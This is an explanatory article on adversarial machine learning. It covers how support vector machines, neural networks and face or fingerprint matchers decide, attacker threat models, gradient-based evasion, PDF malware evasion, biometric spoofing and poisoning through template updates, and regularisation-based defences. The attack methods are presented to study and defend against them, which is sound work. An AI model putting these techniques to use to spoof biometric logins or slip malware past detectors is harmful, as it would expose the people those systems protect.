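# Attacks on support vector machines and neural networks, their defences, and the security of biometric matchers

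## How do support vector machines, neural networks and biometric matchers reach a decision?

Support vector machines (SVMs) and neural networks are machine-learning models that learn from labelled examples how to sort new inputs, such as separating spam from ordinary mail, malware from harmless files, or one person's face from another's. Biometric systems, which recognise people by a bodily or behavioural trait such as a face, fingerprint, voice or signature, use both. Their core component, the matcher, compares a fresh sample with stored data and produces a similarity score. Researchers in adversarial machine learning study how someone can deliberately make these models err, either by crafting inputs for a finished model or by corrupting the data it learns from. Such attacks target the arithmetic that turns an input into a decision, most of which is fairly simple.

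### The support vector machine

An SVM takes its input as a vector x, that is, a list of numbers. For an email these might be counts of certain words. The simplest kind of SVM multiplies each number by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

g(x) = w·x + b

The sign of g(x) = w·x + b gives the class, +1 or −1. The points where g(x) = 0 form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. The weights w set its orientation and b shifts it. The distance from an input to the boundary is |g(x)|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For example, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input (2, 1) gives g(x) = 3·2 + 4·1 − 5 = 5. Since ‖w‖ = 5, the input lies at distance 1 on the positive side.

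Many hyperplanes may separate the same two groups of training points. SVM training picks the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training point. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so one can scale them until the nearest points score exactly +1 or −1. The margin then equals 1/‖w‖, and maximising it means minimising ½‖w‖² while requiring yᵢg(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point xᵢ with label yᵢ (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026, *Mathematics of Data Science*).

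Real classes overlap, and then no hyperplane meets that requirement. One might look for the hyperplane that makes the fewest training errors, but that problem is NP-complete in general, which puts it out of reach for large data sets. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, penalised the size of each violation instead of counting errors. The standard form today minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ))

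The term under the sum is the hinge loss. A training point with yᵢg(xᵢ) = 1.5 has zero loss, one with 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and one on the wrong side with −0.5 has a loss of 1.5. So a point on the correct side still incurs a loss if it is too close to the boundary. The penalty C determines how heavily violations count. A large C pushes the solution towards fitting every training point, including any with a wrong label, while a small C allows some violations in return for a wider margin.

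At the solution, w is a weighted sum of training points, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with each αᵢ between 0 and C. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, sort the training points by this weight:

| Position of the training point | yᵢg(xᵢ) | αᵢ | Effect on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the margin | above 1 | 0 | None |
| On the margin ("support vector") | exactly 1 | between 0 and C | Some |
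| Violating the margin ("error vector") | below 1 | C | The most that C allows |

Many other authors call both influential groups support vectors. Deleting every point beyond the margin and retraining would give the same boundary. The support vectors can be a small minority of the training points, with Cortes and Vapnik reporting a ratio as low as 0.03 in real problems. To move the boundary by tampering with the data, an attacker has to change those few points or add new ones that become support vectors, and C caps the weight of each.

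A flat boundary suits few real problems. The remedy is to map the inputs into a space with more dimensions, where a flat boundary may separate them, and the cost looks prohibitive: Cortes and Vapnik reckoned that a polynomial of degree 4 or 5 on 200 input numbers might call for a billion dimensions. But both the training problem and the decision use the mapped points only through inner products between pairs. A kernel k(x, x′) computes that inner product directly from the original inputs, and the decision function becomes

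g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ε), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant ε controls how fast it falls. Each influential training point shifts g(x) towards its own class, by an amount that shrinks as x gets further from that point. Far from all of these points, every kernel value is close to zero, so g(x) is close to b and the class depends on little more than the sign of b.

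### The neural network and its two gradients

A neural network chains many such weighted sums. Each layer takes the output a of the layer before it, applies a matrix of weights W, adds constants b, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function σ:

a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

The most popular σ is the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear σ, all the layers together would compute a single linear function. A classifier's last layer usually turns its scores into probabilities, one per class.

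Training a neural network requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Gradient descent uses it to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with another batch of examples. Backpropagation computes the gradient by running the input forward through the layers, then working backwards from the error at the output, using the chain rule to find how much each weighted sum contributed. SVM training is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A network's loss has many local minima, and two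 training runs can end with different weights.

The same calculation, carried back one more step, gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. Take a toy network with a single weight, output a = wx and loss (a − y)². With w = 3, x = 2 and a target y = 5, the output is 6 and the loss is 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is 2(a − y)x = 4, so training would lower w. The derivative with respect to x is 2(a − y)w = 6, so someone who controls x but cannot change w can increase the loss by raising x. Raising x from 2 to 2.1 takes the loss from 1 to 1.69.

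Ordinary training does not use the input gradient, but one additional backward step from the first hidden layer computes it, as *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (2015) points out. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses this gradient to show what a trained network associates with a class, by holding the weights fixed and adjusting an image until the score for that class is high. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) applies the same idea to single units inside a network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses the input gradient to make networks misclassify images through changes too small to see. For a linear SVM, the gradient of g(x) with respect to the input is w at every point.

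### From classes to embeddings

A classifier with a fixed list of classes is poorly suited to recognising people, because new people keep enrolling. Face systems therefore train the network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart. An embedding typically has up to about 1,024 numbers, according to *Embedding Non-Distortive Cancelable Face Template Generation* (2024).

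Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network at Google to do this directly. Its embedding f(x) has 128 numbers, scaled so that the vector has length 1. Training runs on triplets: an anchor image, a second image of the same person (the positive) and an image of someone else (the negative). The loss for one triplet is

max(0, ‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² − ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖² + 0.2)

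If the squared distance to the positive is 0.5 and to the negative 0.6, the loss is 0.1. Once the negative is at 0.7 or beyond, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. This is the hinge loss again, with the margin between distances instead of around a boundary. The team used between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people, and reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of face pairs. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that a later network, ArcFace, reached 99.83% on the same set.

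### One verification attempt

Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, divide the operation of a biometric system into enrolment and recognition. Suppose Ana enrols in a banking app. The phone photographs her face, the network computes an embedding, and the system stores it under her name as her template. When someone later opens the app and claims to be Ana, the system compares that person's face with her template. This one-to-one comparison is called verification.

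The camera captures an image. A detector finds the face in it, and an alignment step rotates and scales the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. The network then turns the aligned face into an embedding of 128 numbers, which the matcher compares with Ana's template. A common score is cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is their inner product and runs from −1 to 1. The squared distance between such vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so a squared distance of 0.6 corresponds to a score of 0.70. The system accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold.

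Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The genuine acceptance rate (GAR) is the share of attempts by the right person that the system accepts, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of attempts by the wrong person that it accepts. Take ten invented scores of each kind:

- Right person: 0.88, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.54, 0.43
- Wrong person: 0.58, 0.49, 0.41, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.05

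| Threshold | GAR | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 0% |

Because the two lists overlap, no threshold gets every case right. At 0.50 the system rejects 10% of genuine attempts and accepts 10% of impostor attempts. Engineers call this shared rate the equal error rate and often use it as a one-number summary. The operator can change the threshold without retraining the network, and Bandeira and colleagues stress that the right value depends on the consequences of each kind of error. The threshold also determines how far an attacker must raise a score. The impostor who scores 0.36 needs to gain only 0.04 to pass at the lowest threshold in the table, but 0.24 at the highest.

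Real systems run at far lower false acceptance rates than ten scores can measure. A false acceptance in a single comparison is called a false match. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported that in 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed lowering the maximum false match rate it allows for biometric login from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. NIST's ongoing test of one-to-one face matchers ranks them by the opposite error, the share of genuine comparisons that a matcher rejects. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers the March 2026 standings.

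Identification is harder than checking a claimed identity because the system has to search all the templates for a match. If each comparison has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, a search through 10,000 templates produces at least one false match about 63% of the time. Search systems therefore need much stricter thresholds than a phone does.

### Where each learner sits

In a modern face system, a neural network extracts the features, and a simple distance threshold can then decide whether two faces match. Earlier designs relied more on SVMs. Schroff and colleagues describe one that compressed a network's output and passed it to a group of SVMs, which made the verification decision. In another, by Taigman and colleagues, three networks each produced a distance between two faces, and a nonlinear SVM combined the distances, reaching 97.35% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the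 Wild. SVMs were used in biometrics before deep networks were, and a 1998 tutorial by Burges listed speaker identification and the detection of faces in images among their uses.

An SVM can still fill several roles. It can serve as a personal classifier, trained with one user's samples as the positive class and other people's as the negative. It can combine scores from a face matcher and a voice matcher into one decision. It can also screen captures before they reach the matcher, separating live ones from fakes; Kilany and Mahfouz describe defences in which a two-class classifier does this for digitally altered face images. The SVM's role affects what an attacker can reach. If it works on embeddings, any error in them affects its output, so a change to the photograph that shifts the embedding also shifts g(x). A personal classifier learns from few genuine samples, so each one has more influence,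 and a system that updates its templates with newly accepted samples continues to take in data long after enrolment.

### The assumption both learners share

Textbook guarantees for these models rest on a condition about where the data come from. For a linear classifier without the constant b, Bandeira and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new inputs is at most the average margin loss on the training sample (a capped version of the hinge loss) plus

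2BR/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n)

where B limits the length of w, R limits the length of the inputs, γ is the chosen margin and n is the number of training examples. With BR/γ = 5, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the two added terms come to about 0.015. That is a strong promise, but the proof needs the training examples to be independent draws from one distribution, and the error rate that it bounds is the rate on further draws from that same distribution. Biggio and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption.

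Tests of neural networks usually also assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Schroff and colleagues measured false acceptances on about a million held-out images from the same distribution as the training set, though of different people. The resulting rate applies to impostors who make no effort to pass as someone else.

The assumption that new inputs follow the same distribution as the training data can fail by accident. Faces age, and Jain and colleagues report that face matchers lose accuracy as the time between enrolment and a new photograph grows. An attacker can break the assumption deliberately by choosing an input that the original distribution would almost never produce, so a low average error rate gives little reassurance about such inputs. Biggio and colleagues give the example of a spammer who learns which words a filter penalises and writes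 "che4p" for "cheap". The new message gets past the filter, although the filter is as accurate as before on the mail it was trained on. An attacker who can alter the training data also breaks the assumption, because the model then fits a distribution that the attacker has helped to shape.

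## What can an attacker want, know and change?

A face matcher that stops a stranger with a printed photograph may fail against an engineer with a copy of the network, so a claim that a system is secure needs a description of the attacker. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed a classification of attacks, which later researchers extended. Their running example was a network intrusion detector, which learns to tell break-ins from normal traffic, and they sorted attacks on it by three properties.

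Attacks differ in their influence on training. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack targets the finished model without changing its training. Attacks also differ in the kind of harm they do. An integrity attack gets a break-in past the detector, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the detector becomes useless. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy as a third kind of harm, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner. Finally, attacks differ in specificity, which ranges from one particular break-in to any break-in at all.

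Huang and colleagues also describe an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes that shows how the labels combine. The attacker sends emails containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. After training on these emails as spam, the filter starts to block legitimate mail, and the user may well switch it off. This is a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability. The attack would be targeted if a dishonest business instead filled its emails with words likely to appear in a customer's order to a competitor.

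In a biometric system, an integrity attack lets the attacker pass as an enrolled user, an availability attack locks an enrolled user out, and a privacy attack recovers someone's template. Each can target one particular person or anyone enrolled.

### From labels to an optimisation problem

In their 2014 chapter on SVMs, Biggio and colleagues turned these labels into a model of the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. They require the goal to be a quantity that the attacker tries to maximise, such as the number of spam messages that get through. Knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned parameters and any feedback from the running system. Capability covers whether the attacker can alter training data, test inputs or both, how many samples of each class they can alter, and which features they can change and by how much. The application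 limits these changes. For example, a malware author can add code that never runs but cannot delete the code that does the damage.

The strategy follows from the other three parts. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, writes it in a general form, here with a capital G to keep it apart from the SVM's g(x):

maximise G(a; θ) over all a in A

G is the goal, θ is what the attacker knows, and A is the set of actions within the attacker's capability.

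In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model. If the malicious class is +1, the attacker looks for the altered input x′ with the lowest g(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max. The limit d_max is called the perturbation budget, and the choice of distance d matters as much as the size of the budget. The linear SVM from the previous section has w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so a malicious input (2, 1) has g = 5. If the attacker can move the input a straight-line distance of 1.2, g falls by up to 1.2 times the length of w, or 1.2 × 5 = 6, to −1, and the input passes as legitimate. If 1.2 instead limits the sum of the absolute changes to the two features, the attacker does best by changing only the feature with weight 4. Then g falls by 4.8, to 0.2, and the attack fails. Russu considers the sum of changes suited to text, where a spammer wants to alter few words, and straight-line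 distance suited to images, where small changes to many pixels are harder to see.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model makes as many errors as possible, or specific errors, on later inputs. Calculating these changes is harder because each candidate training point produces a different model.

### Why analysts start with an attacker who knows everything

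*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the training data, features, algorithm and parameters. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but not the data or the parameters. This attacker can collect similar data, perhaps label it by querying the target, and train a surrogate model. An attack that works on the surrogate may also work on the target. An attacker who does not know the algorithm can try the same method with a different kind of surrogate.

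Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker, who can only send queries and supposedly knows nothing about the target, always knows something. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and, if it classifies animals, that it learned from pictures of animals.

Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but secrecy is a weak defence. Barreno and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm is public, as is standard in security. They point out that an attacker who doesn't know the type of decision boundary might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, whereas someone who knows the algorithm could need only a few well-chosen ones. A defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance can therefore fail once the algorithm leaks.

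Testing against a weak attacker can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Biggio and Roli report that Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files in 2013. Their most aggressive attack succeeded 50% of the time against a linear classifier but only 0.025% of the time against an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. They concluded that the nonlinear kernel made the detector robust, but the attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio's group designed an attack for nonlinear models that used the gradient of the decision function, and it evaded both nonlinear SVMs and neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to evade nonlinear PDF detectors.

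Biggio and Roli say that white-box tests give an empirical upper bound on the damage. The best possible white-box attack does give an upper bound, because a less informed attacker with the same goal and the same permitted changes cannot do more damage. But researchers rarely find the best attack, and a better search may do more damage than the test found, so measured robustness is an upper limit on true robustness. Biggio (2025) likewise says in *Wild Patterns*, a keynote that shares its title with the earlier survey, that a failed attack does not show that no successful one exists.

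After the white-box test, the analyst removes the attacker's knowledge one item at a time and varies the attacker's budget. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, because the classifier that is more accurate on clean data may be less accurate under attack. If accuracy stays high when the attacker has only a surrogate but drops sharply in the white-box test, the operator knows which secrets the system depends on.

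### Eleven places to attack a biometric system

An attacker on a matcher also has a location. Earlier work had identified eight vulnerable points in a biometric verification system. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial biometric recognition*, extended the analysis to systems that update their own templates, and Russu's thesis reproduces the resulting map of eleven points:

- The sensor (1).
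- The channels from the sensor to the feature extractor (2), from the extractor to the matcher (4) and from the template database to the matcher (7).
- The feature extractor (3), the matcher (5), the decision threshold (8) and the rule that combines several scores into one (9).
- The template database (6).
- The threshold for updating a template (10) and the update rule (11).

Many attacks at these points don't involve machine learning. For example, someone who replaces Ana's template with their own gets in even if the network is very good. The table separates such attacks from those that exploit how the system computes a score or learns from new samples. The points and most of the defences come from Russu.

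| Attack | Points | Exploits the learner? | Proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with an input computed to score highly | 1, 2 | Yes | Liveness detection, learning methods that allow for manipulation |
| Poisoning through template updates | 1, with effects through 10 and 11 | Yes | Checks for abnormal updates, liveness detection |
| Repeated queries that climb the matching score | 2, 4 | Yes | Protected channels, coarser scores |
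| Plain copy of a trait | 1 | No | Liveness detection, several traits combined |
| Replay of a stolen image or features | 2, 4, 7 | No | Timestamps, challenge and response |
| Malware | 3, 5, 8–11 | No | Secure code, specialised hardware |
| Theft, replacement or deletion of templates | 6 | No | Encryption, revocable templates |

The division is less clear in practice. Russu classifies plain copies and replay as evasion because the attacker's goal is the same, and an attacker can use knowledge from a stolen template to compute an attack.

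### An attacker with one photograph

Suppose an attacker finds a photograph of Ana, the banking-app user from the previous section, on a social network. They can hold things up to the app's camera and see whether the app accepts them. In the threat model's terms, the goal is a targeted integrity violation, the knowledge is one photograph plus accept-or-reject feedback, and the capability is control of the sensor input during verification.

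Russu considers a similar case, in which the attacker has only a latent fingerprint, the mark that a finger leaves on a surface. An attacker who knows nothing about the matcher does best by making a fake as similar as possible to the mark. G then measures similarity to the mark, because the attacker cannot calculate the matcher's score. The equivalent strategy in Ana's case is to make a faithful copy of the photograph.

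A faithful copy of Ana's face may be enough to fool the matcher, because its embedding may lie close to her template. The false acceptance rate is calculated from other people's faces, so it doesn't measure how often such copies are accepted. The main obstacle is liveness detection, which checks for signs such as blinking.

This person cannot inject an image behind the camera or replace the template, because both require access to other points in the system. They cannot tell from a rejection how close the attempt came. They cannot calculate the best possible image for Ana's matcher, but they could obtain another face network, use it as a surrogate and hope that the result transfers. An analyst who assumes an attacker with "only a photograph" has to decide whether to rule out this surrogate attack, and it is hard to see a good reason for doing so.

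Knowing how a matcher works can help an attacker who already has photographs of the victim. In one of Russu's simulations, the attacker had three photographs and knew the feature extractor, the matching algorithm and the rule for combining scores. The photographs scored between 0.46 and 0.56 against the victim's templates, while a face computed from all three scored 0.63. A threshold of 0.60 would therefore have rejected every photograph but accepted the computed face. This is a single example on a simple matcher that predates modern embeddings, so the size of the gain may differ on newer matchers.

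If the app updates Ana's template with samples it accepts, a successful photograph also changes the template, which gives the attacker some influence over training, even if they didn't plan it. Steering the template towards the attacker's own face requires much more knowledge. In Russu's limited-knowledge version of that attack, the attacker uses a photograph from a social network in place of the unknown template, but still knows the feature extractor, the matching and update algorithms and both thresholds.

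### Patching after attacks or designing ahead of them

Many defenders work reactively, studying each attack after it appears and then patching the system. Biggio and Roli give the history of image spam as an example. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers added software to extract the text, along with signatures of known spam images. Spammers responded by adding random noise to the images, and researchers then trained classifiers on visual features. The volume of image spam eventually fell, but Biggio and colleagues doubt that the defences alone caused the decline, since these messages also took more time and bandwidth to send.

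A proactive designer instead goes through this cycle before deployment. The designer chooses a plausible goal, knowledge and capability for the attacker, works out the best attack, measures the damage, adds a defence if necessary and starts again with a different attacker. In their 2015 review, Biggio and colleagues did this for face systems that update their templates, and presented an attack on a previously unknown weakness and a countermeasure.

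The case for designing defences ahead of attacks has limits. In their SVM chapter, Biggio and colleagues concede that this approach does not cover unknown or changing features of the attacker, and claim only that it forces attackers to use more time, skill and resources. They add that in some abstract models a learner that reacts well can compete with a proactive one. Biggio's 2025 keynote still lists unforeseeable threats as an open problem. But a purely reactive approach has an extra drawback for systems that update their templates, because fixing the vulnerability does not repair the templates that the attacker has already altered.

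### How the scheme has changed

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), keeps integrity, availability and privacy as the three kinds of harm for predictive systems, which include biometric matchers. For generative systems it adds misuse, where an attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

For predictive systems, the largest change in the NIST report is in how it describes an attacker's capabilities. Instead of dividing attacks into causative and exploratory, it lists six items: control of training data, of the model, of test inputs and of source code, the ability to send queries, and limits on control of the labels. The list covers attackers who tamper with a model before its user receives it, or who corrupt a software library. It also makes backdoors easier to describe. A backdoor usually requires control of both training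 data and test inputs, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and presents it again later.

In some poisoning attacks, the attacker can add samples but cannot choose how the trainer labels them. A biometric system that updates its templates may let the attacker choose the label, because when someone claims to be Ana and is accepted, the system stores their sample under her name.

Researchers now also study availability attacks on finished models. Biggio and colleagues wrote in 2014 that such attacks were possible in some applications but not of interest at the time. The NIST report now includes energy-latency attacks, in which an attacker with only query access sends inputs that make a network use excessive time or power. Biggio's keynote lists them as sponge attacks and adds a version that poisons the training data.

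The NIST report keeps the white-box, gray-box and black-box levels of attacker knowledge, but its white-box attacker also knows which defences are in place. This covers adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs to get past a particular defence. The report leaves conventional cyberattacks, including those on the platform that runs the model, to traditional security taxonomies. Most of the rows marked "No" in the table above are conventional cyberattacks, so a biometric designer who used only the NIST report would miss them.

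## How are inputs crafted to get past a support vector machine, and what makes that harder?

To get a malicious input past an SVM, an attacker has to lower the input's score g(x) without exceeding the perturbation budget. For most SVMs this is a routine calculation that needs little more than the gradient of g with respect to the input. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) describe the method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013.

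### Descending on the score

The attacker starts from the malicious input and computes the gradient of g there. They move the input a short distance in the opposite direction, which lowers g. If the result exceeds the budget, they bring it back to the edge of the permitted region. They repeat this until g stops falling. Biggio and colleagues make g as low as the budget allows, because the operator could shift the threshold slightly and catch an input that only just crosses the boundary.

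When features can only take whole-number values, such as word counts, the attacker changes the one feature whose permitted change follows the gradient most closely.

For a linear SVM, the gradient is always the weight vector w, so the best direction in which to change the input stays the same. An attacker who wants to keep the sum of the changes small changes the most heavily weighted feature first, then moves to the next when that one reaches its limit.

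For the Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, write γ for 1/2ε, so that k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²). The gradient is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)

A step against this gradient moves the input away from malicious training points and towards legitimate ones.

Since distant training points have almost no effect, the attacker can get stuck. Take an invented SVM with a single feature, one malicious training point at 0 and one legitimate point at 4:

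g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 4)²) + 0.1

The attacker starts at x = −0.5, where g = 0.88. The nearby malicious point dominates the gradient, so descent moves the input left, away from both points. At x = −2, g is 0.12. At x = −3, it is 0.10 and the gradient has almost vanished. The input never passes, although an input at x = 4 would, because g is −0.90 there.

### Adding a pull towards legitimate samples

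Biggio and colleagues deal with this by adding a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate samples. The attacker now minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

where the sum runs over n samples that the classifier labels legitimate. The sum estimates how densely legitimate samples occupy the area around x, h sets how far each one's pull reaches, and λ sets the strength of the pull. In the example above, let the added term be −12 exp(−|x − 4|/4). At x = −0.5 its pull to the right outweighs the slope of g. The score first rises to 1.1 as the input passes the malicious point at 0, then falls below zero at about x = 2.5.

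The extra term also helps an attacker who has only a surrogate model. Where there is no training data, little constrains either model, so a low score on the surrogate is weak evidence of a low score on the target. The models are more likely to agree near legitimate samples.

The added term makes descent take a longer route. Biggio and colleagues showed this with a linear SVM trained to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, limiting the total change to about 2.5% of the largest possible. Without the term, the altered 3 looked only faintly like a 7, but the SVM reliably misclassified it. With the term, the image looked like a mixture of the two digits and the score fell more slowly. Descent can always reach a linear boundary if enough change is allowed, so the term mostly wastes the allowed change in that case.

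### Malicious PDF files

The main experiment concerned PDF files that carry malware. A PDF consists of linked objects, and keywords give the type of each one. The detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared. Removing an object can break the file, but adding one is easy, so the simulated attacker could only increase the counts, up to a limit on the total number of keywords added.

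Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 benign files from the web. They split the files five times into training and test sets of 500 each and averaged the results. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 0.5% of benign files, then measured the share of malicious files it missed as the budget grew from 0 to 50.

With full knowledge of the model, the attacker almost always evaded the linear SVM after 5 to 10 keyword additions, whatever the value of the penalty C. The attack usually began by adding the same keyword repeatedly, because its weight moved the score towards "legitimate" more than any other. The Gaussian SVM was harder to evade, but it also missed more attacks as the number of allowed additions increased.

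In the next scenario, the attacker could not access the model or its training data. They trained a surrogate on 100 files, a fifth as many as in the original training set, labelled by querying the target. The attack succeeded only slightly less often. The true labels worked about as well as the queried ones because the detector classified almost all unaltered files correctly.

As expected from the geometry, the legitimate-density term slowed the attack on the linear SVM but made evasion of a Gaussian SVM with γ = 1 much more likely when the attacker had full knowledge. Biggio and colleagues add in their 2014 chapter that the term did not significantly improve the attack on the Gaussian SVM when the attacker had only a surrogate.

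These attacks changed keyword counts, but evasion has also worked with actual files. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks on PDF detectors, describes researchers who wrote the chosen features directly into malicious files and completely evaded an ensemble of SVMs. The review also covers a search method that needs no gradient. This method varies files at random, keeps the promising ones and runs them to check that the malware still works, but it can require many queries.

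### The smallest change that crosses a linear boundary

For a linear SVM one can calculate exactly how hard evasion is. Moving from x to x′ lowers the score by w·(x − x′), and for any way of measuring the change this drop is at most the size of the change times the *dual norm* of w. The dual norm is the largest drop in score that one unit of change can buy. A malicious input with score g(x) therefore needs a change of at least

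g(x) / (dual norm of w)

to reach the boundary, and some change of exactly that size gets there. The table compares two SVMs that give an input the same score, g = 2. Their absolute weights have the same total, but the second spreads it evenly.

| What the budget limits | Dual norm of w | Smallest change, w = (3, 1) | Smallest change, w = (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | Largest absolute weight | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 |
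| Straight-line distance | Length of w | 2/√10 = 0.63 | 2/√8 = 0.71 |
| Largest change to any feature | Sum of absolute weights | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

Spreading a support vector machine's weights evenly across features means an attacker must change an input by 50% more to get past it, when the change is measured as the total across all features. The gain is small when the change is measured as straight-line distance, and there is none when the attacker can change every feature by the same amount.

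Limits on the features also make evasion harder. If neither feature can move by more than 0.5, the attacker facing w = (3, 1) gains only 1.5 from the first feature and has to get the rest from the second, which raises the total change from 0.67 to 1. Russu therefore recommends bounded feature values, which ordinary data scaling often provides.

### Regularisation as protection against disturbance

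The ½‖w‖² term in SVM training is a form of regularisation. It penalises large weights and is usually justified as a way to prevent overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that it also defends against a particular opponent.

Their opponent may shift the training points, as long as the lengths of all the shifts add up to no more than c. The learner wants the boundary with the lowest hinge loss after the worst such shifts. If no hyperplane separates the training data, this problem has exactly the same solutions as minimising

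c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ))

with no opponent at all. The standard SVM squares the norm, which is equivalent after a suitable change to the constant.

Shifting a point by a given length raises its loss by at most ‖w‖ times that length, so shifts with a total length of c can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖. The opponent can reach this maximum by using the whole allowance to move one point that is already on the wrong side of the boundary directly away from it. With ‖w‖ = 5 and c = 0.2, the worst case adds exactly 1 to the total loss. If the data were separable, all the points might lie well beyond the margin on the correct side, and part of the allowance would be used up moving a point to the margin, which adds no loss.

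The same result holds for other measures of change if the matching dual norm replaces the length of w. A designer can therefore use it to choose a penalty that suits the expected attacker.

This guarantee is weaker against evasion than it may seem, because all the training points share the allowance c. Someone who sends malware can alter every file, with a separate limit for each. Xu and colleagues considered this kind of attacker and noted that giving each of m points its own allowance can lead to a penalty as large as mc‖w‖, which they regard as too conservative. That judgement is fair for random noise but less convincing when an attacker edits every malicious input.

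### Matching the penalty to the attacker

Before this theory was applied to evasion, researchers had recommended evenly spread weights on heuristic grounds. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, used the dual norm to work out when the advice is right. Against an attacker who pays for the sum of changes, the SVM should minimise the largest absolute weight plus the hinge loss:

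max |wⱼ| + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ))

This infinity-norm SVM tends to make many weights equal in size. Training it means solving a linear programme, which is simpler than the standard SVM's quadratic problem.

The group compared the infinity-norm SVM with the standard SVM and three other variants on spam and PDF malware. The spam features recorded whether each of 200 words was present, and the PDF features were counts of 114 keywords. Each data set supplied 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, half for training. The infinity-norm SVM lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more words or added more keywords. On handwritten digits, it also did better when the limit was on the sum of the attacker's changes, but the standard SVM did better when the limit was on the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

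Russu's thesis repeats the comparison with 5,000 emails, this time measuring detection at a fixed 1% false-alarm rate, and the pattern is the same. Neither SVM is more secure in general, so the designer has to predict which changes will be easy for the attacker to make.

Even weights have a practical drawback, because a filter with no zero weights has to compute and store every feature. That matters on phones and embedded devices. Demontis and colleagues proposed a compromise penalty,

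(1 − ρ) Σ|wⱼ| + ρ max |wⱼ|

where a small ρ favours weights of exactly zero and a large ρ favours even ones. In their tests it gave much sparser classifiers for a modest loss of security.

They also measured evenness directly, as the average absolute weight divided by the largest absolute weight. This gives 0.67 for w = (3, 1) and 1 for w = (2, 2). On the PDF data, the compromise SVM scored lower on evenness than the standard SVM but was harder to evade. This is because the attacker can only add keywords. Adding a keyword with a positive weight makes a file look more malicious, so only the negative weights help the attacker, but the evenness measure counts all the weights.

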